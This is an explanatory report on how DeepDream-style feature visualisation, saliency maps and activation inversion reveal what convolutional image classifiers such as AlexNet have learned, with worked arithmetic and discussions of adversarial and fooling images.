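# DeepDream and Neural Style Transfer as Ways to See What Convolutional Networks Have Learned

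## How an image can be made from a trained network

DeepDream and neural style transfer, both introduced in 2015, are ways of making pictures with a neural network. DeepDream exaggerates the patterns that one part of the network already detects in a photograph. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of a second image, usually a painting. Both methods use an image classifier, a program that labels the content of a photograph, so neither needs a network designed for drawing. They alter an image little by little until certain numbers inside the classifier reach values the user has chosen. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace this procedure to 2009 work by Erhan, Bengio and others, who used it to find out what a network had learned.

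### What a convolutional network computes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The calculation runs in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of a 2012 paper, describes the network that most people now call AlexNet. It is a convenient example because several of the later experiments use it or a closely related network.

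AlexNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 363 weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The computer places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the image value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter four pixels and repeats this until it has covered the image. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), keeps the positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result at each position is an activation, and the full 55 by 55 grid of activations is the filter's feature map. The word "unit" can mean a single artificial neuron, which is one position in one feature map, or a whole channel, which is one filter at all positions.

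A filter uses the same weights at every position in an image, so a pattern that activates it at the top left will also activate it at the bottom right. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains in general terms how this sharing also greatly reduces the number of weights. The filters in AlexNet's first layer need about 35,000 weights, whereas the layer would need about 44 billion if every neuron had its own weight for every input number.

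The next step, pooling, shrinks the feature maps. AlexNet keeps only the largest activation in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which reduces the maps from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27. Filters in the second layer work on these maps instead of on pixels, so they respond to combinations of first-layer patterns over a wider stretch of the image. Three more layers follow the five convolutional ones, and each of their neurons connects to every neuron in the layer before. The last layer outputs 1,000 numbers, one per category, called class scores or logits. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probability of a class therefore depends on the other classes' scores as well as its own. If two classes score 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second score drops to −2, the first class's probability rises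 to 0.98, even though its own score has not changed.

According to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google post that introduced DeepDream, the early layers of a network respond to edges and corners, the middle layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the final layers to whole buildings or trees. This is the usual account, and some of the evidence for it comes from synthetic images. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) made such images for MobileNet, a small convolutional network. The images showed stripes and edges for the early layers, honeycombs and grids for the middle ones, and patches resembling fur and eyes for the late ones.

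### ImageNet and the black box

The weights come from training on labelled photographs, which for nearly all the networks in this report come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which follow the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database. The annual competition used a subset with 1,000 categories and, from 2012, 1,281,167 training images. The organisers gathered candidates from image search engines, using queries in several languages, and paid people online to vote on whether each picture contained the intended object, with several votes per picture. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five errors.

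Two features of this dataset affect what networks learn from it. First, 120 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Second, each image in the classification task has only one label. The label "whippet" does not mark which pixels belong to the whippet, so if whippets usually stand on grass, a network can also use the grass to identify them.

AlexNet won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (Top-5 error is the share of test images for which the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses.) Anyone with the file could print out all 60 million of its weights, but Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that there was still "little insight into the internal operation" of such models, which left their builders to improve them by trial and error. A first-layer filter can be viewed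 as a small patch of colour, but a filter in AlexNet's fourth layer is a block of 3 by 3 by 192 weights that act on other feature maps, so it can't be viewed as a picture in the same way.

This is what people meant by calling neural networks black boxes. Davide Castelvecchi gives an early example in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016). In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer a Humvee. It did well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau had to test the software's responses to different visual stimuli extensively before he found that the network had been using the grassy roadside to judge the direction of the road. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher quoted in the article, is less troubled by opacity and remarks that people trust their brains all the time without knowing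 how they work. That seems fair for a system working on familiar ground, but the Humvee's network failed when it reached an unfamiliar setting.

Pomerleau's remedy resembles a method from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. Researchers can study a unit in a network in a similar way, by running many photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to either the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack an image that would show which. In principle, making an image from scratch avoids both problems.

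### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

Training starts from random weights. The computer runs some labelled photographs through the network and sums up the errors in one number, the loss. It then works out how fast the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. The list of these rates is the gradient, and the algorithm that computes it, backpropagation, works backwards from the output layer by the chain rule of calculus. Each weight w then takes a small step that reduces the loss L:

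w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Training AlexNet meant repeating this step for five to six days on two graphics processors. The photographs and their labels stayed the same, and only the weights changed.

To make an image, one swaps the roles. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, keep the weights at the values that training gave them and use backpropagation to find the gradient with respect to the input image. If a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for image x, and ε is a step size, the update is:

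x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

The sign is now a plus because the aim is to raise the activation, and the procedure is called gradient ascent. When its target is a chosen unit, researchers call it activation maximisation and the resulting picture a feature visualisation.

A unit with only two input pixels can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose it computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and the image is (0.5, 0.2), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The activation is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Raising the first pixel by a small amount d raises the activation by 2d, and raising the second by d lowers it by d, so the gradient is (2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the image moves by (0.2, −0.1) to (0.7, 0.1), and the activation rises to 1.3. A second step gives (0.9, 0) and an activation of 1.8. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the best possible image is (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, with an activation of 2.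 Someone who had never seen the formula could correctly conclude from that image that the unit detects a bright-to-dark edge.

Compare a step on the weights of the same unit. They are (2, −1), and the gradient of the activation with respect to them is the image itself, (0.5, 0.2). A step of 0.1 gives weights of (2.05, −0.98) and lifts the activation from 0.8 to about 0.83. Here the image is just as it was, and the unit has become a slightly different detector. (Real training would follow the gradient of the loss, which may call for a lower activation.)

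Gradient ascent can also fail to start in this example. At (0.1, 0.5), the sum inside the brackets is −0.3, so the activation is 0, and small changes to either pixel leave it at 0. The gradient is therefore zero, and the image doesn't change. In a full network, as Simonyan and colleagues set out, the gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive, and through max-pooling only to the position that held the largest value. Both conditions depend on the image, so the computer has to recalculate the gradient after every step, whereas in the toy example it stayed at (2, −1). Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 steps per image, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, take 2,560. They reach a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, though a quite different image might activate the unit more.

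The method requires only the gradient of the chosen number with respect to the input, so it also works on networks without convolution. Zhu and Cangelosi apply it to a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates them using a mechanism called attention. They get recognisable ladybirds and pineapples from its class scores, though the pictures are more diffuse than those from the convolutional networks.

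However, the update rule raises the activation without doing anything to make the image look like a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels and raised AlexNet's score for "bell pepper" with no other constraint. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but it looks like noise to a person. If the ascent starts from a photograph, it can easily produce an adversarial example, an image that the network mislabels because of changes so slight that a person may miss them. Olah and colleagues suspect that pooling and filters that skip pixels, as AlexNet's do, partly cause the noise because both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they say that nobody fully understands the cause.

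The usual remedy is an image prior, or regulariser, which is a penalty R(x) for looking unlike a natural image. The computer then maximises a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. R might, for instance, grow with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are mostly small in photographs and large in noise. But the finished picture then reflects both the network and someone's assumptions about what natural images look like, and it can be hard to tell which of them a given detail came from.

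### What to increase or match

The optimisation can raise a number other than one unit's activation. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) treats making several kinds of synthetic image as one optimisation problem with different objectives. Suppose a layer has three units, and a photograph gives them activations of 3, 0 and 1.

- **Raise one unit or class.** The objective is the first activation alone, say, and the other two may do anything. With a class score in place of the activation, the result is a picture of what the network has learned about that class.
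- **Raise a whole layer.** In Mahendran and Vedaldi's version the photograph's own activations serve as the weighting. The first unit counts three times as much as the third and the silent one not at all, so the ascent strengthens whatever the layer already detects. They call this caricaturisation. DeepDream belongs here; Olah and colleagues write its objective as the sum of the squared activations in the layer.
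- **Match another image.** The target is now exactly (3, 0, 1), and the computer reduces the squared distance to it. An activation of 4 on the first unit is as much of an error as 2. If the target activations come from a photograph, the procedure is inversion, and it shows how much of the photograph a layer has kept. One can also match statistics, such as how strongly pairs of feature maps occur together, and ignore where in the image they do so. Style transfer combines the two, with activations from one image and statistics from another.

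### Saliency maps

Saliency maps are easy to confuse with the methods above because they also start from a gradient with respect to pixels, but they leave the image unchanged. To make one, Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels of an existing photograph. They ignore the signs, keep the largest value among the three colours at each pixel, and display the result as a grey picture in which brighter pixels have more influence on the score. For the two-pixel unit at (0.5, 0.2), the map is (2, 1), so the first pixel has twice as much influence as the second.

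Such maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with an error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on class labels, without any boxes.

Olah and colleagues call this second line of work attribution, to distinguish it from feature visualisation. A saliency map applies to one decision about one photograph. For a picture of a bird on a branch, it might highlight the bird's head, which would rule out the branch as the reason for the label, but it would not show whether the head's colour, outline or texture had raised the score. A synthetic image for the class "bird" can show a colour, an outline and a texture, because the ascent had to create them. However, it is not tied to any photograph, so one has to test separately whether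 the same features decided the label of a real picture.

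## Class images from ImageNet classifiers, 2009 to 2015

Activation maximisation began with networks trained without labels. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used a deep belief net, in which each layer learns the statistics of the layer below, and a stack of denoising autoencoders, in which each layer learns to restore an input corrupted with noise. They trained both on 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 100,000 patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12 pixels. As with AlexNet, only the first layer's weights made sense as pictures.

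For a unit in the second or third layer, Erhan and colleagues looked for the image x that gives the highest activation a(x) among all images of a fixed norm:

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ was the average norm of the training images. Without some such limit, a linear unit would have no best image, because doubling every pixel value doubles its output. For the earlier two-pixel unit 2x₁ − x₂, without its ReLU and with ρ = 1, the best image is (0.89, −0.45), which is the weights (2, −1) scaled down. The method therefore returns a scaled copy of the filter for a first-layer unit.

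Each run started from random pixels, and the program rescaled the image to norm ρ after every step. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced digit-like shapes, and units trained on photographs produced gratings and corners. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same picture, since a third-layer unit could have many separate maxima. They also fed each finished picture to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was meant for. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended at the same picture. They suspected that the method had worked only because their images were simple, though they thought convolutional networks might extend it to more complex images. An input to AlexNet has about a thousand times as many numbers as a 12 by 12 patch.

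### Maximising a class score

Simonyan and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to try the method on an ImageNet classifier. Labelled training made it easy to choose a unit, because each output belongs to a named class. The network in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) learned from unlabelled YouTube images, so before its builders could visualise a unit that responded to cats, they had to find one by testing the network's units on 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures.

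The classifier of Simonyan and colleagues resembled AlexNet but had fewer filters, and its top-5 error was 17.7%. For a class c, they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the class score and λ‖I‖² is an image prior known as an L2 penalty. They started from the zero image. Because they had subtracted the average training image from every photograph before training, zero stands for that average, and a negative value means darker than average. At the end they added the average back so that the picture could go on a screen.

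For the two-pixel unit, the penalty stops the pixel values from growing without limit. With λ = 0.5, gradient ascent maximises 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5(x₁² + x₂²), whose gradient is (2 − x₁, −1 − x₂). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the image moves to (0.2, −0.1), then to (0.38, −0.19), and converges in ever smaller steps to (2, −1), where the gradient is zero. With λ = 1 it converges to (1, −0.5), and with λ = 0.25 to (4, −2), so for this unit λ changes only the contrast.

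In a deep network the effect is less simple, but the penalty still depends only on the size of the pixel values. One pixel with a value of 10 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred pixels with a value of 1, which discourages isolated extremes. But randomly shuffling the pixels of a photograph would not change the penalty, so it does little to favour a photograph over noise of the same contrast.

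Even so, the pictures had recognisable content. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) picked out dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and noted that some parts, such as the ears, appeared many times in one image. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that a single image captured different aspects of a class.

### Why the score and not the probability

It might seem more natural to maximise a class's probability. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this because, as in the earlier two-class example, it can rise merely because another score falls. The gradient makes the point exactly. If P_k is the probability of class k, then

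∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ P_k ∇S_k)

where the sum runs over all classes. The first term in the brackets adds features of class c. The second removes features of whichever classes are currently likely. A picture for "whippet" could thus gain probability by looking less like a greyhound, without looking any more like a whippet. Simonyan and colleagues did try maximising P_c, and report that the results were not visually prominent.

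In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that the softmax is harder to optimise through. This is also plausible from the formula, because if 1,000 classes start out about equally likely, the factor P_c in front is about 0.001 and the gradient is tiny. An equivalent logarithmic form of the objective should ease this problem, but in their experience it worked no better than the raw probabilities. This somewhat favours the original explanation, though they describe working experience and not a controlled comparison.

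Zhu and Cangelosi still maximised class scores in 2025, for the same reason. *DEXTER* (2025) uses the logarithm of the class probability instead, but it generates its images with a diffusion model trained on real pictures, which keeps them realistic whatever the objective.

### Noise that gets a high score

While Simonyan and colleagues were making class images, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used the same kind of gradient to produce adversarial examples. They started from a photograph x that the network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for a small change r that minimised

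c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. They adjusted c to find a change that was as small as possible but still worked. With AlexNet they turned randomly chosen photographs into "ostriches" that looked the same as before. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

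On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. The network still got 51% of the digits right under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left them hardly readable, so the size of the changes alone does not explain their effect. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the adversarial changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, they also caused 43% errors in a second network trained on different digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

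Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation based on addition. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, as many as AlexNet has, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If every input changes by 0.007, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each change adds only 0.00007 to the score, but together they add about 10.5. The odds of this class relative to any class whose score has not changed then rise more than 30,000-fold. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by about 0.03.

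ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to weighted sums for the same reasoning to apply. To test this, they took some handwritten digits and, in a single step, raised or lowered every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% (confidence is the probability that the softmax gives to the chosen label). The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits.

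This also explains much of the trouble with plain gradient ascent. It follows all the small weights at once, and the quickest gain comes from a pattern spread thinly over the whole image. Training does little to discourage such patterns because photographs rarely contain them.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, offer a tentative hypothesis for why the noise is so fine-grained. Photographs contain more coarse variation than fine detail. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five coarsest edge filters had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. The second layer may therefore need larger weights on the fine filters for fine detail to have any influence. Backpropagation would multiply the gradient by those same larger weights, so gradient ascent would add too much fine detail to the image.

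### Fooling images

An adversarial example still contains the original photograph, but Nguyen and colleagues tested how a network responds to images that show nothing recognisable. They used a version of AlexNet and an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm stores the best image so far for each of the 1,000 classes. It repeatedly picks one, alters it at random, and keeps the new version for any class where the network gives it a higher probability than the stored image.

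The outcome depended on how the algorithm stored an image. When it could change each pixel separately, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations the network's median confidence in them was 21.6%, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. In the other version, a small evolving formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical and repeating patterns. The median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, and many images exceeded 99.99%. The network's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly. Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the probabilities of 20 classes and reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable pictures.

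Their explanation is that a classifier only has to separate the classes. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, and the region for "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a very high probability for "starfish" even if it is far from any photograph of one.

The fooling images still had some features of their classes. The one for "starfish" had orange on a watery blue, the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements by hand, the network's confidence often fell slightly. Extra copies of a part therefore raised the score, even when there were more than any real object has. The researchers inferred that the network had learned parts and textures better than overall shape.

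Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the geometric structure in the fooling images came from the search procedure and was not needed to fool a network. When they fed random noise to a network trained on digits, it gave some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98% of cases. Their claim holds for the small networks they tested, but the static-like images did poorly on most ImageNet classes, so structure evidently helped there. Both views can be partly right, since the symmetry and repetition came from the formula and the orange and blue came from selection by AlexNet.

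To test whether training could remove the problem, Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class to ImageNet, filled it with 9,000 fooling images and trained a new network. Median confidence on newly evolved images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of formula into the fooling class, so it had learned to spot the style. With handwritten digits, the algorithm still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining.

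### Blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same evidence. Perhaps the networks did contain the information for a recognisable picture, and earlier priors had been too weak to bring it out. Instead of a penalty, they applied an operation r to the image after each step:

x ← r(x + ε · ∂a/∂x)

They combined four such operations, on a network almost identical to AlexNet:

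- Decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1. This is nearly the same as the L2 penalty, which with λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1 also shrinks each value by a tenth per step.
- Gaussian blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine noise. To save time, they applied it only at every fourth step.
- Clipping by size sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero. Almost every pixel can raise the activation a little, so without clipping the whole background fills with faint patterns.
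- Clipping by contribution sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the activation. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of 51,529 pixels, so they estimated it by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. For 2x₁ − x₂ at (0.9, 0.1), the contributions are 1.8 and 0.1, and the second pixel would go first.

Too much of any one operation could spoil the picture or stop the ascent from working. Yosinski and colleagues therefore tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and picked four. For the class "gorilla", one combination gave a few important regions on an empty background. Another, with no blur, gave fine detail. A third, with the strongest blur and hardly any decay, gave broad smooth shapes. They judged this the best and used it for most of their published pictures.

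The pictures were clearly better. Those of beetles, for instance, had a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. Yosinski and colleagues wrote that one can nearly always guess the class from a set of such pictures. This was their own impression of examples they had selected, and they did not test it on other people.

The clearer pictures also received lower confidence scores. In an earlier trial of decay, blur and clipping, Nguyen and colleagues found that decay alone lowered the average confidence from 99.99% to 98.6%. With more blur, many classes never reached 99%, although some pictures became easier to recognise.

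### How much of the picture comes from the prior

Ten years later, plain ascent still has the same defect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that it often produces fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples. *SALVE* (2025) still uses an L2 penalty, along with random shifts of the image and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The noise does maximise the score, but it reveals little about how the network handles photographs, which is what most people want to know.

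A prior makes the picture readable but also affects what it shows. The gorilla pictures all come from the same network and class score, and only the operations after each step differ. One shows fine detail and another shows smooth shapes, so we can't tell from either one whether the network relies on fine detail to recognise a gorilla. A blur can even hide what a unit detects. Suppose it replaces each pixel with three quarters of its own value plus a quarter of its neighbour's. The ideal image (2, −1) for the two-pixel edge detector becomes (1.25, −0.25), and the activation falls from 5 to 2.75. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes regularisation as a "pre-interpretation", a step that shapes the picture before anyone interprets it.

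Yosinski and colleagues have a good reply, at least for simple priors. Blurring and clipping contain no information about beetles, so a beetle-shaped structure 100 pixels across must come from the network's weights. They also describe a fifth-layer unit for which the nine training images that activated it most strongly showed dog faces and no flowers. The unit also responded to flowers on a blanket in a webcam picture. Its synthetic images partly showed flowers, which blurring could not have added.

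This reply leaves out the choice among 300 settings. People who pick the combination whose image looks most like a gorilla will tend to get a recognizable gorilla, even if what the network has learned about the class is stranger.

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) generated images using CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. Changing the pixels directly to fit a description produced adversarial patterns. They then built the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and optimised all the layers at once, with random shifts and added noise. This produced natural-looking volcanoes and winter streets without training an image generator, which supports the view that the earlier priors were too weak. But they also had to steer the optimisation away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise the subject's name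 tended to appear in the picture. The lettering reflected something CLIP does respond to, which the more natural picture hides.

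## Reconstructing a photograph from a network's internal activations

Inversion looks for an image that reproduces a particular photograph's activations, so the result can be compared with that photograph. Any detail of the photograph that is missing from the result may be something the layer has lost. A class image has no original to compare it with, so nobody can say for certain which of its details are wrong.

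Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied this idea to a close copy of AlexNet. If x₀ is the photograph and Φ(x₀) is the list of activations it produces, they look for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the two lists of activations. Style transfer later reused this distance as its content loss. Dividing by the squared norm of the target activations puts layers with large and small activations on the same scale. R_α and R_V are image priors, each weighted by its own λ. The search starts from random noise, so everything specific to the photograph has to come from Φ(x₀).

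### The total variation penalty

R_α adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values. Doubling a value multiplies its share of the penalty by 64, which keeps pixels within a normal range. R_V, the total variation penalty, is a precise form of the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels mentioned earlier:

R_V(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^(β/2)

Here i and j number the rows and columns, so each pixel is compared with its neighbours to the right and below. The standard exponent is β = 1. If the brightness along one row rises from 0 to 1, a single jump adds 1 to the penalty, and four steps of 0.25 also add 1 in total. Along a line, the penalty is therefore the same for a sharp edge and a gradual slope.

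In two dimensions, setting β = 1 produced isolated spikes in the reconstructions. Because of pooling and filters that skip pixels, the activations constrain the image mainly at scattered points. The penalty for a bright patch on a flat background is roughly its height times its perimeter, so making the patch as small as possible minimizes the penalty for supplying brightness at one of those points.

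With β = 2, the single jump still adds 1 to the penalty, but the four steps together add only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Gradual slopes are now penalised less than sharp jumps, and the spikes disappeared. The change also blurred the real edges of objects, so the pictures looked washed out. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted this and used β = 2. They note that an exponent below 1 would fit the statistics of photographs better but would make the spikes worse.

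Mahendran and Vedaldi also raised λ_V from 0.5 for the early layers to 50 for the late ones, partly because the results were easier to interpret. As with the gorilla pictures, they were choosing settings partly by eye, but here the results can be checked against the original photograph. In their longer 2015 paper, they count DeepDream among the methods that build on this work.

### What survives at each depth

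Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer for 100 photographs outside the network's training set. They report the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the photograph's, as a percentage of the average distance between two different photographs.

| Layer | Error | What the reconstruction looks like |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | Almost the photograph itself |
| Third convolutional | 14.4% | Photographic, somewhat fuzzy |
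| Fifth convolutional | 25.7% | Photographic, fuzzier |
| Second fully connected (4,096 numbers) | 17.1% | Parts similar to the original's, but not identical |
| Class scores (1,000 numbers) | 8.5% | A sketch in which some parts are still identifiable |

The reconstruction from the class scores has the lowest error but looks least like the photograph, because the error is measured on activations and not pixels. Matching 1,000 class scores is easier than matching the tens of thousands of numbers in an early layer, and an image can match the scores without looking much like the photograph. Some of the error also comes from the prior. With λ_V at 0.5, the fifth convolutional layer's error would have been 12.6%.

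The longer paper checked whether such errors matter by testing whether AlexNet gave each reconstruction the same label as its photograph. With a suitable prior for each layer, the labels matched more than 80% of the time in most cases.

### Several images from the same numbers

The 1,000 class scores cannot determine about 150,000 pixel values, so many different images must produce the same scores. The earlier two-pixel unit, 2x₁ − x₂, shows how to find out what such images have in common. For the image (0.5, 0.2), its activation was 0.8. If we try to recover the image from that number alone, without a prior, gradient descent from (0.2, 0.3) ends at (0.48, 0.16), and from (0.9, 0.5) it ends at (0.7, 0.6). Both images give an activation of 0.8. They differ by (0.22, 0.44), so the unit does not respond to a change that raises the second pixel by twice as much as the first, which we could not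 have learned from one reconstruction alone.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also repeated the search from different noise. If two images produce identical activations in one layer, every later layer receives identical input, and the network gives both images the same label. Differences between the reconstructions therefore do not affect what the network computes from that layer onwards.

Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the last layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. The longer paper repeats the experiment with VGG-VD-16, a deeper network. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer differed slightly in the position of the legs. Reconstructions of an abstract painting shared the same texture but differed in their individual edges and patches of colour. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deepest layers treat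 the original and a scrambled collection of its parts as equivalent. This fits the earlier fooling images, where extra copies of a part raised the network's confidence.

The matches are only approximate, however, so a different picture could also result from a poor search. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 searches for each of 24 photographs. For most settings the errors hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. They varied more with the strongest prior, which was used for the deepest layers, where reconstructions differ most. For those layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi had to rely on the weaker test of whether the label stayed the same.

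The prior also restricts which images the search can find. With a much weaker prior, the search matched the activations very accurately but produced images that barely resembled anything natural. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, deliberately left out priors and asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. For the final layers of all ten image networks they tested, people did little better than chance, although each network still recognised its own images. Other networks generally did not recognise them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images optimised to match several networks at once can be recognisable, which also suggests that much of the noise is specific to one network.

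Feather and colleagues argue that priors hide how much a network's invariances differ from human ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi defend priors, arguing that these networks work on photographs, so their responses to other images are of little interest. Priors are reasonable for finding which photographs a network confuses, but they make the flamingos a selected sample, which doesn't show how many unnatural images the network would also represent as the same bird.

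### Training a second network to do the inversion

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a trained network, the inverter. They ran the ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet and trained the inverter to predict each photograph from the resulting activations. They trained a separate inverter for each layer and kept AlexNet's weights fixed. A trained inverter took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

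The inverter also has a different objective. If φ stands for the activations and f for the inverter, training minimises the average of

‖x₀ − f(φ)‖²

which compares pixels and not activations. The best possible f returns the average of all natural images that could have produced φ. If an object might be in either of two places, the average shows a faint version in both, so blur indicates what the activations leave undecided. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, give the example of black and white zebra stripes. A plain grey image has half the error of a perfect set of stripes that is one stripe out of place.

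Pictures reconstructed from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked much like the originals. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, and pictures from the later layers were blurry. Even pictures made from the class probabilities, though, showed the colours and rough contours of the original. The search method, by contrast, produced pictures from the same depth that were sharper but had lost colour and position.

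Dosovitskiy and Brox examined this with a photograph of a red apple, which they also recoloured green and blue. They could recover the colour from the class scores. They then set either the five highest scores or the other 995 to zero, and the reconstruction depended mostly on the 995. This suggests why the two methods disagree. Small mismatches in hundreds of low scores add little to the squared distance, so the search can end with the wrong colour or position and still have a low error. An inverter can learn what those small differences indicate. If this is right, the flamingos in different places produced nearly, but not exactly, the same scores, which still carried some information about where the bird was.

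Dosovitskiy and Brox also retrained AlexNet's weights together with the inverter's, only for reconstruction, to separate the effect of AlexNet's training from that of its layer sizes. The pictures from the upper layers became much better. Evidently, the layers had room for more detail, and training for classification had discarded it.

In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) reconstructed images from the activations of VGG-19, another deep classifier, using random weights instead of trained ones. The reconstructions were better than those from the trained network. A faithful reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything. The details missing from a reconstruction reveal more about what training has done.

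### What the inverter adds

An inverter trained on more than a million photographs can fill in missing details with what is usual in those photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrated this with HOG and SIFT, two older hand-designed methods that describe an image by the directions of its edges. They computed both from grey versions of the photographs, so the descriptions contained no colour. The inverters still often produced the right colours for grass, trees, sea and sky, though they left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

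Green grass in a reconstruction from AlexNet might therefore come from the inverter. The blue apple is better evidence that AlexNet's activations retain colour, because an inverter that filled in the usual colour of apples would have made it red or green.

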